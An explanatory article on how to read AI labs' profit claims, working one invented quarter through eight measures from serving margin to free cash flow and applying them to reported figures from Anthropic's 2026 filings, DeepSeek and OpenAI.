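# How to read AI labs' profit claims: GAAP profit, operating profit, EBITDA and positive cash flow

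## One quarter of an invented AI lab, measured eight ways

AI labs such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, train large AI models and sell access to them. Training a model and running it for customers both take a great deal of computing capacity, known in the industry as compute, which is usually a lab's largest cost. "Profit" can mean several different measures, each of which omits different costs, so a lab can truthfully report a profit on one and a heavy loss on another.

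Anthropic's accounts for 2026 are an extreme case. They became public on October 26, when the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a US company must file before it first sells shares to the public. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, April to June. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) notes that this was the company's first operating profit. Yet Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year that ended in June, which *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) ranks among the largest half-year losses of any company in history.

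Both figures are correct under GAAP (generally accepted accounting principles, the US rules for company accounts). The difference in period explains almost none of the gap, since Anthropic's operating loss over the full six months was $693 million, less than a hundredth of the net loss. Most of the rest, $72.4 billion, was an accounting charge for a rise in the value of notes that Anthropic had issued to investors. No cash left the company because of this charge, which is why *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) refers to a "paper deficit".

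Anthropic's shares have traded on Nasdaq since November 19, after an IPO that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), so figures like these will now come out every quarter. The easiest way to see how they fit together is to calculate each one from the same facts for a much smaller, invented lab with round numbers.

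### The three statements

A company's accounts consist mainly of an income statement, a balance sheet and a cash flow statement. The income statement shows what the company earned over a period and what it cost to earn it. *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007), a brochure from the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), compares it to a set of stairs: revenue is at the top, each step down subtracts another group of costs, and net income, the "bottom line", is at the bottom. Several well-known profit measures are subtotals partway down.

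The balance sheet lists what the company owns (its assets) and what it owes (its liabilities) on one date. The difference is equity, which belongs to the shareholders. Like the income statement, the cash flow statement covers a period, but it records only money that actually came in or went out. It has three parts: cash flows from running the business, from investing (such as buying machines), and from financing (such as selling shares or repaying a loan).

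The income statement and the cash flow statement differ because companies prepare the first using accrual accounting. They record revenue when they deliver a service, and a cost when they use up what they bought, regardless of when the money moves. Suppose a business customer pays a lab $12,000 on January 1 for a year's access to a model. The lab has all $12,000 in cash that day, but it earns only $1,000 of revenue in January. The other $11,000 remains on the balance sheet as a liability at the end of January, because the lab still owes the customer eleven months of service.

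A lab can also pay cash before it records the full expense. If it buys $250 million of chips and expects them to last five years, it spends the cash at once, but its income statement spreads the cost over twenty quarters at $12.5 million each. This quarterly expense is called depreciation, or amortization for intangible assets such as patents. Some expenses never involve cash. If a lab pays an engineer partly in shares, the shares are an expense under GAAP, although no money leaves the lab's bank account.

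Accrual figures rest on estimates, such as how long a chip will stay useful, and cash figures depend on when people pay, so neither is inherently more honest. A company should not pass one off as the other. *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (SEC staff, 2022) gives the example of a company that earns its revenue evenly over a contract but presents an adjusted figure as though it had earned the revenue when it sent the bill. The SEC's staff may treat such a figure as misleading.

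### The invented quarter

The lab below does not exist, and its numbers are chosen to be easy to add up. All amounts are in millions of dollars, for one quarter:

- Revenue: 1,000
- Compute for serving customers, meaning the cost of running models for the people who pay for them: 400
- Compute for training new models: 300
- Salaries and other cash costs: 200
- Stock-based compensation, meaning pay in shares or options: 150
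- Depreciation: 50
- Interest income on the lab's savings: 20
- Loss on revaluing convertible notes: 600
- Tax: none
- Increase in customer prepayments: 80
- Capital expenditure, meaning cash spent on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings: 250

For simplicity, the lab rents the compute in the second and third lines and pays all its cash bills within the quarter. The depreciation is on machines it owns.

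**Serving margin.** Revenue of 1,000 less 400 of compute for serving customers leaves 600, or 60% of revenue. Labs often call this the compute margin, a measure that companies define themselves. The closest standard accounting measure is gross margin, the share of revenue left after the whole cost of revenue, which usually excludes training too. In *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears*, Dina (2026) reported an 80% margin of this kind for Anthropic, excluding the cost of training its models.

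**Operating loss.** Operating income, also called operating profit or loss, is revenue minus all operating expenses, before financing items and tax. Starting from the 600, subtracting training leaves 300, and subtracting salaries and other cash costs leaves 100. Stock-based compensation takes the total to minus 50 and depreciation takes it to minus 100, so the lab has an operating loss of 100. *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings* (Gerut, 2026) describes the measure as a test of whether a business covers costs like salaries, compute and research.

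**Adjusted operating profit.** Adding the 150 of stock pay back to the operating loss of 100 gives a profit of 50. "Adjusted" means that this is a non-GAAP measure, which the company defines itself by adding items to a GAAP figure or removing them. Stock-based compensation is the usual item to add back, though a company may add others. (Anthropic's version also excludes non-cash charitable contributions.) A table called a reconciliation lists each difference between the adjusted figure and the nearest GAAP one. Here the only item would be the 150 of stock pay.

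**Net loss.** Net income is what remains after every expense, financing item and tax. It is what people usually mean by "GAAP profit", although operating loss is also a GAAP figure. Starting from its operating loss of 100, the lab adds 20 of interest income and subtracts 600 for the notes, which gives a net loss of 680.

The 600 is the fair-value change on the lab's convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If the shares become more valuable, so does the right to exchange the loan for them, and a lab that carries its notes at current value must record the increase as a loss. Good news about the company therefore makes the loss bigger. Gerut, writing before Anthropic's accounts were public, described the difference between operating profit and net income as interest and taxes, which is the normal case. For the invented lab, as for Anthropic, the notes account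 for far more of the difference than either.

**EBITDA** stands for earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. The SEC's staff take "earnings" to mean net income, so the calculation starts from the lab's net income of minus 680. There is no tax to remove. Subtracting the 20 of interest the lab received and adding back 50 of depreciation gives minus 650.

A common shortcut for EBITDA is to add depreciation to operating income, which gives minus 50 here. The shortcut matches the proper method when interest and tax are the only items below the operating line. At this company the two differ by 600, the full loss on the notes, and under the staff's guidance the shortcut figure should not be labeled simply "EBITDA".

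**Adjusted EBITDA** is EBITDA with further items removed, chosen by the company. The invented lab removes the 600 loss on the notes and the 150 of stock pay, which raises the figure from minus 650 to 100. Adding the 50 of depreciation to the adjusted operating profit of 50 gives the same result. The adjustments total 750, which is three quarters of the lab's revenue.

**Operating cash flow** is the cash received minus the cash paid in running the business. To calculate it, companies usually start from net income and reverse the entries that involved no cash. The lab's net loss is 680. Adding back the 600 on the notes, the 150 of stock pay and the 50 of depreciation gives 120. Customers also paid 80 more in advance than the lab earned from earlier prepayments, which brings operating cash flow to 200.

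We can check this by counting the money directly. The lab received 1,080 from customers and 20 in bank interest, or 1,100 in total. It paid 400 for serving, 300 for training and 200 for salaries and other costs, or 900 in total. The difference is again 200.

**Free cash flow** is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure, which here is 200 minus 250, or minus 50. It is a non-GAAP measure, and the SEC's staff noted that it has no uniform definition. They also warned companies not to imply that they can spend it as they like, because many have debt payments or other unavoidable expenses that the calculation does not deduct. Reporters might call this a cash burn of 50, although that term has no fixed meaning either.

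These changes also have to balance on the balance sheet. Assuming the lab raises no money during the quarter, its cash falls by 50. Its equipment rises by 200, because it bought 250 of new machines and wrote off 50 of the old ones, so its assets rise by 150. Its liabilities rise by 680, because its liability for the notes grows by 600 and it owes customers 80 more in future service. Shareholders' equity falls by 530, because the net loss takes away 680 and stock pay, which staff received in place of cash, adds back 150. Liabilities and equity together therefore rise by 150, the same as assets.

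### The eight results side by side

| Measure | Result ($ millions) | Costs it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Serving margin | 600, or 60% of revenue | Training 300; salaries and other cash costs 200; stock pay 150; depreciation 50; loss on notes 600 |
| Operating loss | −100 | Loss on notes 600 |
| Adjusted operating profit | 50 | Stock pay 150; loss on notes 600 |
| Net loss | −680 | None, though it takes in the new machines only gradually, as depreciation |
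| EBITDA | −650 | Depreciation 50 |
| Adjusted EBITDA | 100 | Depreciation 50; stock pay 150; loss on notes 600 |
| Operating cash flow | 200 | Stock pay 150; depreciation 50; loss on notes 600; the 250 spent on new machines |
| Free cash flow | −50 | Stock pay 150; loss on notes 600; depreciation 50, in place of which it deducts the full 250 for new machines |

Four of the results are positive and four are negative. Without saying anything false, the lab could announce an adjusted operating profit, positive adjusted EBITDA or positive operating cash flow, and a critic could report a loss of 680.

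The measures also react differently when the facts change. If the lab had paid its staff the 150 in cash instead of shares, the operating loss, net loss and EBITDA would stay the same. But with no stock pay to add back, the adjusted operating profit of 50 would become a loss of 100, and adjusted EBITDA would fall from 100 to minus 50. Operating cash flow would drop to 50 and free cash flow to minus 200.

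If the noteholders had exchanged their notes for shares before the quarter began, the net loss would shrink from 680 to 80 and EBITDA would improve from minus 650 to minus 50. Nothing else in the table would change, and the lab would have the same customers, models and money in the bank. If the customers had prepaid nothing extra, only the two cash measures would change, to 120 and minus 130.

Training, by contrast, affects seven of the eight results. If the lab had trained no models that quarter, each of those seven would be better by 300, and the operating loss of 100 would be an operating profit of 200. Only the serving margin would be unchanged, at 60%. These figures don't show whether a lab could stop training for long and keep its customers.

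In practice, the eight figures seldom appear together. More often a headline gives one number, and the reader has to find out which of the eight it is and what it leaves out. The easiest order to follow is that of the accounts, from revenue down to net income and then to cash. Step 1 is to find out who states the figure, for what period and under which rules. Step 2 is to check whether it counts training compute. Step 3 is to put back the costs that an adjusted operating profit leaves out, and Step 4 is to see what EBITDA omits when a lab owns its machines instead of renting them. Step 5, which covers Anthropic's $80.7 billion, is to explain the gap between operating profit and net loss. Step 6 is to compare the profit with the cash. Step 7 is to compare it with the lab's spending commitments, because contracts for future compute can be larger than everything in the table and are not included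 in a quarter's results. Readers can then try all seven steps on OpenAI's accounts for 2025 and early 2026.

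## Step 1: find out who states the figure, for what period and under which rules

A figure for any of the eight measures can come from audited accounts, a regulatory filing, an investor's slide or an executive's passing remark, and figures from all four look alike in a headline. The first step is therefore to establish where the number came from, which months it covers and whether any accounting rules governed it.

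### How far to trust each kind of source

Audited annual accounts are the most reliable source. An outside accounting firm tests the company's books against evidence such as contracts, invoices and bank records, then gives an opinion on whether the accounts follow GAAP. Anthropic had to include audited annual accounts in its registration statement, so its 2025 revenue, $4.585 billion according to the research firm Sacra, is an audited figure.

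Interim accounts in a filing come next. All of Anthropic's 2026 figures are of this kind, and they are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Auditors usually review interim accounts by asking questions and looking for odd movements, but they do not test them as they would in an audit. Legal liability is the stronger check. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company over a material misstatement in its registration statement, even an innocent one. They can also sue the directors and the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) unless these took reasonable care. SEC staff also read the filing and send the company questions. The SEC will publish its correspondence with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), and the letters should include the company's reasons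 for its accounting choices.

None of this is official approval. Anthropic stated on the cover of its S-1 that the information was incomplete and might change, and that the SEC had not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. It is a crime to tell investors that the SEC has done so.

Preliminary figures are a company's own count of a finished period before it has closed its books, and nobody outside the company has to check them. Projections are even weaker evidence, because the period isn't over and they can only be checked against later accounts. A company raising money has a reason to project a good result, but also a reason to keep the projection low enough to beat comfortably.

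A leak can contain any kind of figure. The reporter may have seen near-final accounts or a forecast, or may have spoken to one person who remembered a number, so a leaked figure is at best as reliable as its source.

Remarks by executives are usually the least precise, and even a true one can mislead. In March 2026 Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, declared in a court filing that the company's revenue to date exceeded $5 billion. Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer and persistent critic of the AI industry, read this minimum as an estimate. In *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*, Zitron (2026) concluded that it could not be reconciled with leaked revenue figures and that the leaks were therefore suspect. Later accounts support the leaks. Anthropic took in $4.585 billion in 2025 and $4.731 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone, so by early March its total was well past $5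 billion.

The period matters as much as the source. Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million from April to June 2026 but an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of the year, so its operating loss from January to March was about $1.67 billion. It had another operating loss of $567 million from July to September, which brought the total for the first nine months to a loss of $1.26 billion.

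Run-rate revenue can also mislead, because it doesn't cover a real period. A company takes recent revenue, often one month's, and scales it up to a year. Anthropic's run rate was $65 billion in July, Dina reported, but its revenue for the nine months to September was $33.2 billion. A margin calculated from a quarter's profit and a run rate is meaningless.

### Anthropic's second quarter, from May to October

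In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported on financial projections that Anthropic had shared with investors during a funding round. PYMNTS's *Anthropic On Track for First Operating Profit as Revenue Surges* (2026) summarizes the projections, which put revenue at $10.9 billion and operating income at $559 million for the June quarter, which still had almost six weeks to run. Anthropic also cautioned that it might not stay profitable for the full year because it planned to spend more on compute. The previous summer, it had told investors not to expect a full-year profit before 2028.

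Some coverage soon dropped the caveats. *Anthropic Reportedly Reaches Profitability as Claude Wins Over Businesses* (Curry, 2026), published on May 22, described the $559 million as something that revenue growth had already produced. It credited the figure to the Financial Times, while Quartz (2026) credited it to Reuters, which had cited one person familiar with the matter. The figure probably had a single origin, the forecast that Anthropic had given its investors, so seeing all three outlets named doesn't mean that three sources confirmed it.

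The evidence supports reports that this figure already left out stock-based compensation, so the "operating profit" of May was an adjusted figure, though it wasn't labeled as one. According to PYMNTS, the projected operating profit included the cost of training models but excluded stock pay. In August the Journal wrote that Anthropic had previously excluded stock pay from its adjusted profit. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* and Outlook Business' *OpenAI's Q2 revenue rose 18% sequentially to $6.7 billion* both repeat this. All of these reports trace back to one newspaper, but nothing in the later filings contradicts them.

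The next version came in August, after the quarter had ended. Lipschultz and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*, saw documents in which Anthropic told prospective investors that its revenue was above $11.5 billion and that it had earned "positive adjusted operating income". The article gives no amount for the profit and warns that the figures could change. The Journal could not tell how Anthropic had calculated its adjusted profit.

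Some outlets filled the gap with the old forecast. Zhitong Finance's *The AI competition has entered the “ROI decisive period* (2026) reported an actual adjusted profit of about $559 million and a margin of about 5%, the result of dividing May's projected profit by August's revenue. It also repeated an estimate that Anthropic's GAAP operating profit would exceed $1 billion in the third quarter, but Anthropic had an operating loss that quarter.

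The public filing settled the matter on October 26. Anthropic's GAAP operating income for the second quarter was $974 million on revenue of $11.555 billion. Sacra puts the adjusted operating margin at 19%, which works out at roughly $2.2 billion. (Step 3 goes through the items between the two figures.)

| When | Figure for April to June 2026 | Status | Deducts stock pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Operating profit of $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion | Projection, quarter unfinished | No |
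| August | "Positive adjusted operating income", no amount; revenue above $11.5 billion | Preliminary, unpublished | Probably not |
| October | GAAP operating income of $974 million on revenue of $11.555 billion | Unaudited accounts in a filing | Yes |
| October | Adjusted operating income of about $2.2 billion | Company-defined measure | No |

Anthropic's May forecast of $559 million and its result of $974 million were both called operating profit, but the forecast excludes stock pay and the result includes it. If you compare them directly, Anthropic seems to have beaten its forecast by about three quarters. The closest match for the forecast is the adjusted figure of $2.2 billion, about four times as much, though Anthropic may have changed other parts of the definition in between.

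Anthropic's adjusted figure leaves out costs that came to about $1.2 billion in the second quarter. With costs that large and everything else exactly on plan, the projected profit of $559 million would have been a GAAP operating loss of around $650 million. The May headline "first operating profit" turned out to be correct under GAAP only because the quarter went far better than forecast.

Revenue was about $650 million higher than projected, which explains part of the surprise. Compute explains more of it, because Anthropic had expected to spend 56 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue and, by Tully's figures, spent about 48.

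In May, Zitron attributed the profit to a temporary discount. Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, with a reduced fee in May and June while the capacity came online. He argued that the profit would vanish at full price, but he did not know the size of the reduction. Two free months would have been worth $2.5 billion, more than the whole GAAP operating profit, while a small reduction would have changed little. Anthropic was also presumably receiving less capacity during those months, so not all of the reduction was a discount.

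The third-quarter results partly support him. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, shows the operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributed it mainly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost much more than its long-term contracts, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Expensive compute did reduce the margin, but without the donation charge Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so two low-cost months don't fully explain the second-quarter profit.

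In September Dina had relayed reports that Anthropic expected a second straight quarter of adjusted operating profit. That also came true. Sacra gives an adjusted margin of 15% for the third quarter, but the GAAP result was a loss. The reports were accurate, but a reader who took "second straight profit" at face value would have been surprised in November.

The leaks were fairly accurate on revenue and poor on profit. Reporters put first-quarter revenue at $4.8 billion ($4.731 billion as filed), second-quarter revenue at $11.5 or $11.6 billion and, as Williams noted before the amendment, third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion ($16.956 billion as filed). Profit is harder to leak accurately because it is a small difference between two large numbers and depends on a definition that headlines rarely include.

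### What the US rules require, and of whom

Two sets of SEC rules govern non-GAAP measures. Congress ordered them in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, and they took effect in 2003.

Regulation G covers all public statements, including press releases and investor calls. A company that uses a non-GAAP measure in one must also give the most directly comparable GAAP figure and reconcile the two. For a forecast, it must provide the reconciliation only as far as it can without unreasonable effort. The measure must not be misleading, even with a reconciliation.

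Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K, which covers documents filed with the SEC, is stricter. The company must present the GAAP figure with equal or greater prominence and explain why it thinks the adjusted figure is useful to investors. It may not call a charge non-recurring if a similar one occurred in the past two years or is reasonably likely to occur in the next two, though it can still exclude the charge without that label. This matters for Anthropic because Dina cites a Bloomberg description of the excluded costs as exceptional or one-time items, but the filed definition excludes stock pay, which a company that pays its staff in shares incurs every quarter.

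The SEC's staff explain how they read these rules in their guidance on non-GAAP measures, which isn't legally binding but which companies seldom ignore. Under the December 2022 version, a performance measure may mislead if it excludes normal, recurring cash expenses that the company needs to run its business. An expense counts as recurring even if it comes at irregular intervals. For an AI lab, the obvious example is training compute, which the lab must repeatedly pay for in cash to stay in business. An adjusted operating profit that excludes it would be hard to defend in a filing. The same objection doesn't apply to stock pay or Anthropic's non-cash charitable contributions, because they use no cash. This helps explain which costs labs exclude from their adjusted profits.

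Under the same guidance, a company that reports EBITDA must reconcile it to net income, and one that reports free cash flow should describe how it calculates it. Informal claims don't come with these explanations. Zitron's piece, for example, wrongly treats Anthropic's operating profit and EBITDA as the same thing.

Regulation G applies to companies that have registered securities with the SEC or must file regular reports with it, so it did not apply to Anthropic before its IPO in November. Item 10(e) applied from the time Anthropic filed for its IPO, so neither rule covered the May projections. Anthropic submitted a draft filing confidentially in June and did not have to publish its accounts until 15 days before it began presenting to investors. For most of the summer, the SEC's staff could therefore examine numbers that outside readers could not see.

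A private company's investor deck thus needs no reconciliation and no GAAP figure. The law against fraud still applies, because it covers the sale of any security, listed or not. In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, with deceiving investors from whom it had raised more than $700 million. Theranos had told them that it would generate over $100 million of revenue in 2014, and it generated little more than $100,000. But an honest projection made on a reasonable basis is lawful even if it turns out wrong, and an adjusted profit figure is generally lawful if investors understand how it is defined. People who read about the deck in a newspaper often don't know the definition.

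GAAP leaves some choices open, so two labs' GAAP figures are not necessarily comparable. When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud company, the lab may record the full price as revenue and the cloud company's share as a cost (gross), or record only what it keeps (net). The treatment depends on who controls the service before the customer gets it. Operating profit in dollars is the same either way, but net reporting gives lower revenue and a higher margin. Axios cites a source familiar with Anthropic's finances who estimated that switching to net would lower the company's revenue by 6% to 10%.

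Comparisons that mix adjusted and unadjusted figures are worse. In August, Outlook Business compared Anthropic's small adjusted profit with OpenAI's second-quarter operating loss of $12.3 billion, which counted stock pay as an expense. The gap is so wide that using the same definition for both companies would not reverse their ranking, but the size of the gap in that comparison means little.

A change to GAAP will soon make some adjustments easier to check. In November 2024 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes GAAP, issued a standard that requires public companies to show in the notes how much employee compensation, depreciation and amortization each expense line of the income statement contains. It applies to financial years that begin after December 15, 2026. The standard doesn't require companies to break out rented compute, so readers will still depend on voluntary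 disclosure for a lab's largest cost.

### The international rule from 2027

Outside the United States, most large companies report under IFRS, the international accounting standards. A new standard, IFRS 18, applies to financial years that start on or after January 1, 2027, and companies must restate the 2026 figures they show for comparison.

IFRS 18 brings many adjusted profits into the financial statements. If a company uses its own subtotal of income and expenses in public communications to express management's view of its performance, the standard calls that subtotal a "management-defined performance measure". The company must list all such measures in a single note, explain how it calculates each one and why it is useful, and reconcile each to the nearest IFRS subtotal, showing the tax effect of every adjustment. Because the note is part of the financial statements, auditors have to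 examine it. US auditors give no opinion on the adjusted figures in a company's press release.

The definition excludes free cash flow, which is not a subtotal of income and expenses, and any figure that a company mentions only in speech or on social media. Anthropic and OpenAI report under US GAAP, so the standard will matter mainly for labs that list elsewhere, for instance in Europe or Hong Kong.

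### Whether adjusted figures inform or mislead

Researchers have studied this mostly at companies that were already listed, and the results are mixed. Bhattacharya, Black, Christensen and Larson (2003), in *Assessing the Relative Informativeness and Permanence of Pro Forma Earnings and GAAP Operating Earnings*, collected 1,149 press releases from 1998 to 2000 that reported adjusted ("pro forma") earnings. Share prices around the announcement tracked the adjusted figure more closely than GAAP operating earnings, and the adjusted figure also predicted later earnings better. This suggests that companies were often removing items that really were temporary.

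*The Predictive Value of Expenses Excluded from Pro Forma Earnings* (Doyle, Lundholm and Soliman, 2003) found that larger exclusions predicted lower cash flows in later years, so the excluded expenses mattered more than the companies had implied. Investors were slow to notice, and the shares of companies with large exclusions did worse in the years that followed. An adjusted profit may be a better single number than GAAP earnings and still be too high, if some of the costs it leaves out recur.

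A reader's experience can also affect how they respond to an adjusted figure. *The Effects of Pro Forma Earnings Disclosures on Analysts' and Nonprofessional Investors' Equity Valuation Judgments* (Frederickson and Miller, 2004) reports an experiment in which professional analysts and business students received an earnings announcement with either GAAP figures alone or the same GAAP figures plus a higher adjusted figure. The students valued the shares more highly when they saw the adjusted figure, but the analysts did not.

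Regulation G seems to have improved the quality of adjusted earnings. In *SEC Scrutiny and the Evolution of Non-GAAP Reporting*, Kolev, Marquardt and McVay (2008) found that after the SEC stepped in, the costs companies excluded were more often temporary, and the companies that stopped reporting adjusted earnings had tended to be those with the lowest-quality exclusions. But the items companies labeled "special" became less temporary, which suggests that some had moved ordinary expenses under that heading. An investor deck from a private lab is closer to the conditions before 2003, with no reconciliation for an analyst to check.

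## Step 2: check whether training compute is counted

Labs use similar chips for training, which produces a model, and inference, which runs the finished model to answer users' requests. The narrowest profit claims count only inference costs, which can leave out most of a lab's compute spending. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025.

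### What each claim counts

Inference compute serves paying users and free users. Training compute covers the final run that produces a model for release and the research runs before it, such as small experiments, tests of new methods and failed attempts. Profit claims differ in which of these four compute costs they deduct from revenue.

| Claim | Paying users | Free users | Research runs | Final training runs |
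|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Profitable on inference" | Yes | Often unstated | No | No |
| Compute margin, as OpenAI uses it | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gross margin | Yes | Varies | No | No |
| "Each model pays for itself" | Yes, though examples may ignore it | Varies | Varies | Only that model's own run |
| GAAP operating profit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Profitable on inference" has no standard definition. It may mean that the average paid request costs less to answer than the customer pays for it, or that total revenue exceeds the total cost of inference. A lab with hundreds of millions of free users could easily pass the first test and fail the second.

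Companies have some discretion over gross margin, even though it is an accounting term. A lab might count the compute for its free service as a cost of revenue, or as a marketing expense because free users are potential customers. Counting it as marketing gives a higher gross margin.

The division between serving and training is partly a judgment too, because a lab can move the same chips from one job to the other within hours. Suppose the invented lab from the opening example reclassifies 50 of its 400 in serving compute as research. Its serving margin rises from 60% to 65%, but its operating loss stays at 100.

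### DeepSeek's 545%

The Chinese lab DeepSeek published unusually detailed inference figures on March 1, 2025. They cover 24 hours of service for its V3 and R1 models and show a "theoretical" profit equal to 545% of cost.

DeepSeek used an average of 1,814 Nvidia H800 chips over the day and assumed each would cost $2 an hour to rent, for a total of $87,072.

DeepSeek calculated revenue from tokens, the small pieces of text that labs use to measure and bill usage. The Decoder reported that the models processed 608 billion input tokens and produced 168 billion output tokens, and that 56.3% of the input came from a cache of text the system had already processed. DeepSeek priced all the tokens at R1's rates, which were 14 cents per million for cached input, 55 cents for other input and $2.19 for output. That comes to about $48,000, $146,000 and $368,000 respectively, for a total of $562,027.

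The theoretical profit is therefore $474,955 a day, according to Wenxuecity (2025), a Chinese-language news site. DeepSeek divides this by cost to get 545%. Profit margin normally means profit divided by revenue, which gives 84.5% for the same day. The difference matters when comparing labs, since a 70% margin on revenue would be 233% by DeepSeek's method.

DeepSeek cautioned that its actual revenue was "substantially lower" than the theoretical figure, according to Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins*. V3 cost customers less than R1, the website and app were free, and customers got a discount at night. DeepSeek didn't disclose its actual revenue, but 15.5% of the theoretical revenue would have covered the $87,072. If it collected a third, its margin on revenue would still have been above 50%.

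The cost figure also covers only a single day of inference, so it excludes training, research and salaries, as Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek's 'Theoretical' Profit Margins Are Just That* (2025) points out. DeepSeek also moved machines to research and training at night, when demand fell, and charged inference only for the machines it was using. Inference used 278 eight-chip machines at its peak and about 227 on average. A lab that had to keep the peak number available all day would have paid about $107,000, and the ratio would have been 426%.

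DeepSeek's numbers are good evidence that a lab can run a large model for much less than the list price of its output, but they don't establish whether DeepSeek made money, even on that day.

### OpenAI's compute margin and gross margin

*OpenAI sees better margins on business sales, report says* (Bergen, 2025) relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI's compute margin reached 70% in October 2025, up from 52% at the end of 2024 and about half the October level in January 2024. This margin deducts only the cost of running models for paying users, so it leaves out the cost of serving free users. The report relied on one person familiar with the figures, and OpenAI said it had not released them.

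OpenAI's reported gross margin for 2025 was much lower, at 33%. Most of the gap comes from the cost of serving free users. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) gives reported figures of about $4.5 billion for serving paying users in 2025 and more than $8 billion for inference in total, so free users cost OpenAI around $4 billion.

Deducting only the $4.5 billion from revenue of $13.1 billion leaves a margin of 66%. This is a plausible average for the year, since the margin began near 52% and had reached 70% by October. A gross margin of 33% implies total inference costs of about $8.8 billion. Free users therefore account for the whole difference between the two margins, roughly 33 percentage points.

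Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier, also reportedly takes about 20% of OpenAI's revenue under a separate agreement. Sevilla and colleagues leave this payment out because they see it as a division of profits between the two companies, but they note that GAAP would normally count it as a cost of revenue. Counting it would cut the gross margin by about 20 points. Using OpenAI's leaked audited accounts for 2025, Cape Fear Advisors calculate in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that about 81% of the cost of revenue went to Microsoft, but that total alone doesn't separate rent for compute from any share of revenue.

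The other item is where OpenAI records the cost of free users. OpenAI reportedly spent $2 billion on sales and marketing in the first half of 2025, compared with $300 million in all of 2024 according to an earlier report. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that the larger number includes inference for free users. If so, a gross margin taken from OpenAI's own accounts could be higher than 33% without any change in the business.

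In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company was "profitable on inference" and would be very profitable if it didn't pay for training. The reported figures support the first claim, since about a third of revenue was left after all inference costs, including those for free users. The second claim looks too optimistic. An investment memo by Galileo Research (2026), which draws on leaked accounts, puts OpenAI and Anthropic only "near" operating profitability without training costs. The more detailed estimate below is about break-even for late 2025.

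### "Each model pays for itself"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a more ambitious argument that counts training. In an August 2025 interview with John Collison, the president of the payments company Stripe, he used made-up numbers to explain how every model could be profitable while the company lost more each year. A lab spends $100 million training a model in 2023, and the model earns $200 million in 2024. In 2024 the lab also spends $1 billion on the next model, which earns $2 billion in 2025. In 2025 it spends $10 billion on the model after that.

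| Year | Revenue from last year's model ($ millions) | Cost of training the next model | Company's result | Result for the model on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 100 | −100 | None on sale |
| 2024 | 200 | 1,000 | −800 | +100 |
| 2025 | 2,000 | 10,000 | −8,000 | +1,000 |

The arithmetic is right, and it applies to any business scaling up quickly. If a model earns *m* times what it cost to train, and its successor costs *g* times as much to train, the lab's profit or loss for the year is the old model's training cost times (*m* − *g*). Here *m* is 2 and *g* is 10, so the lab loses eight times the old model's training cost. It would make a profit in any year when the new model cost less than twice as much to train as the old one.

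The conclusion depends on some simplifications, including Amodei's choice to leave out the cost of inference. With that cost included, the model in the example makes money only if its serving margin is above 50%. At OpenAI's 33%, the $200 million of revenue would leave $66 million to cover the $100 million spent on training, so the model would lose money. At the 80% that Dina reported for Anthropic this year, the same revenue would leave $160 million.

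The example also assumes that each model sells for a full year, and it counts only the cost of that model's own training. Real models may sell for a shorter time, and labs also have to pay for the research runs that led to them.

### Whether GPT-5 paid for itself

Sevilla and colleagues tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-5, because more data was available on OpenAI's finances than on other labs'. OpenAI doesn't publish its revenue by model, so they treated everything the company sold between GPT-5's release on August 7, 2025 and GPT-5.2's release on December 11 as one bundle.

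They estimated the bundle's revenue at about $6 billion. OpenAI's monthly revenue had just passed $1 billion in July and was about $1.7 billion by the end of the year, so the average over the four months was close to $1.5 billion. They put the costs of running the bundle at:

- Inference for paying and free users: $4 billion
- Staff, mostly stock pay: $1 billion
- Sales and marketing, without the compute for free users: $0.5 billion
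- Legal, office and administrative costs: $0.2 billion

The estimated gross margin was about 30% (range 25% to 45%). After other costs, excluding research and development, the operating margin was about −5% (range −30% to 10%). Subtracting Microsoft's share of revenue, about $1.2 billion, would make this a clear loss.

They then compared the gross profit of about $2 billion with the cost of developing GPT-5. They estimated that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025, or about $5 billion in the four months between releasing o3, its previous major model, in April and releasing GPT-5. On these numbers, GPT-5 earned back well under half of its development cost before OpenAI replaced it.

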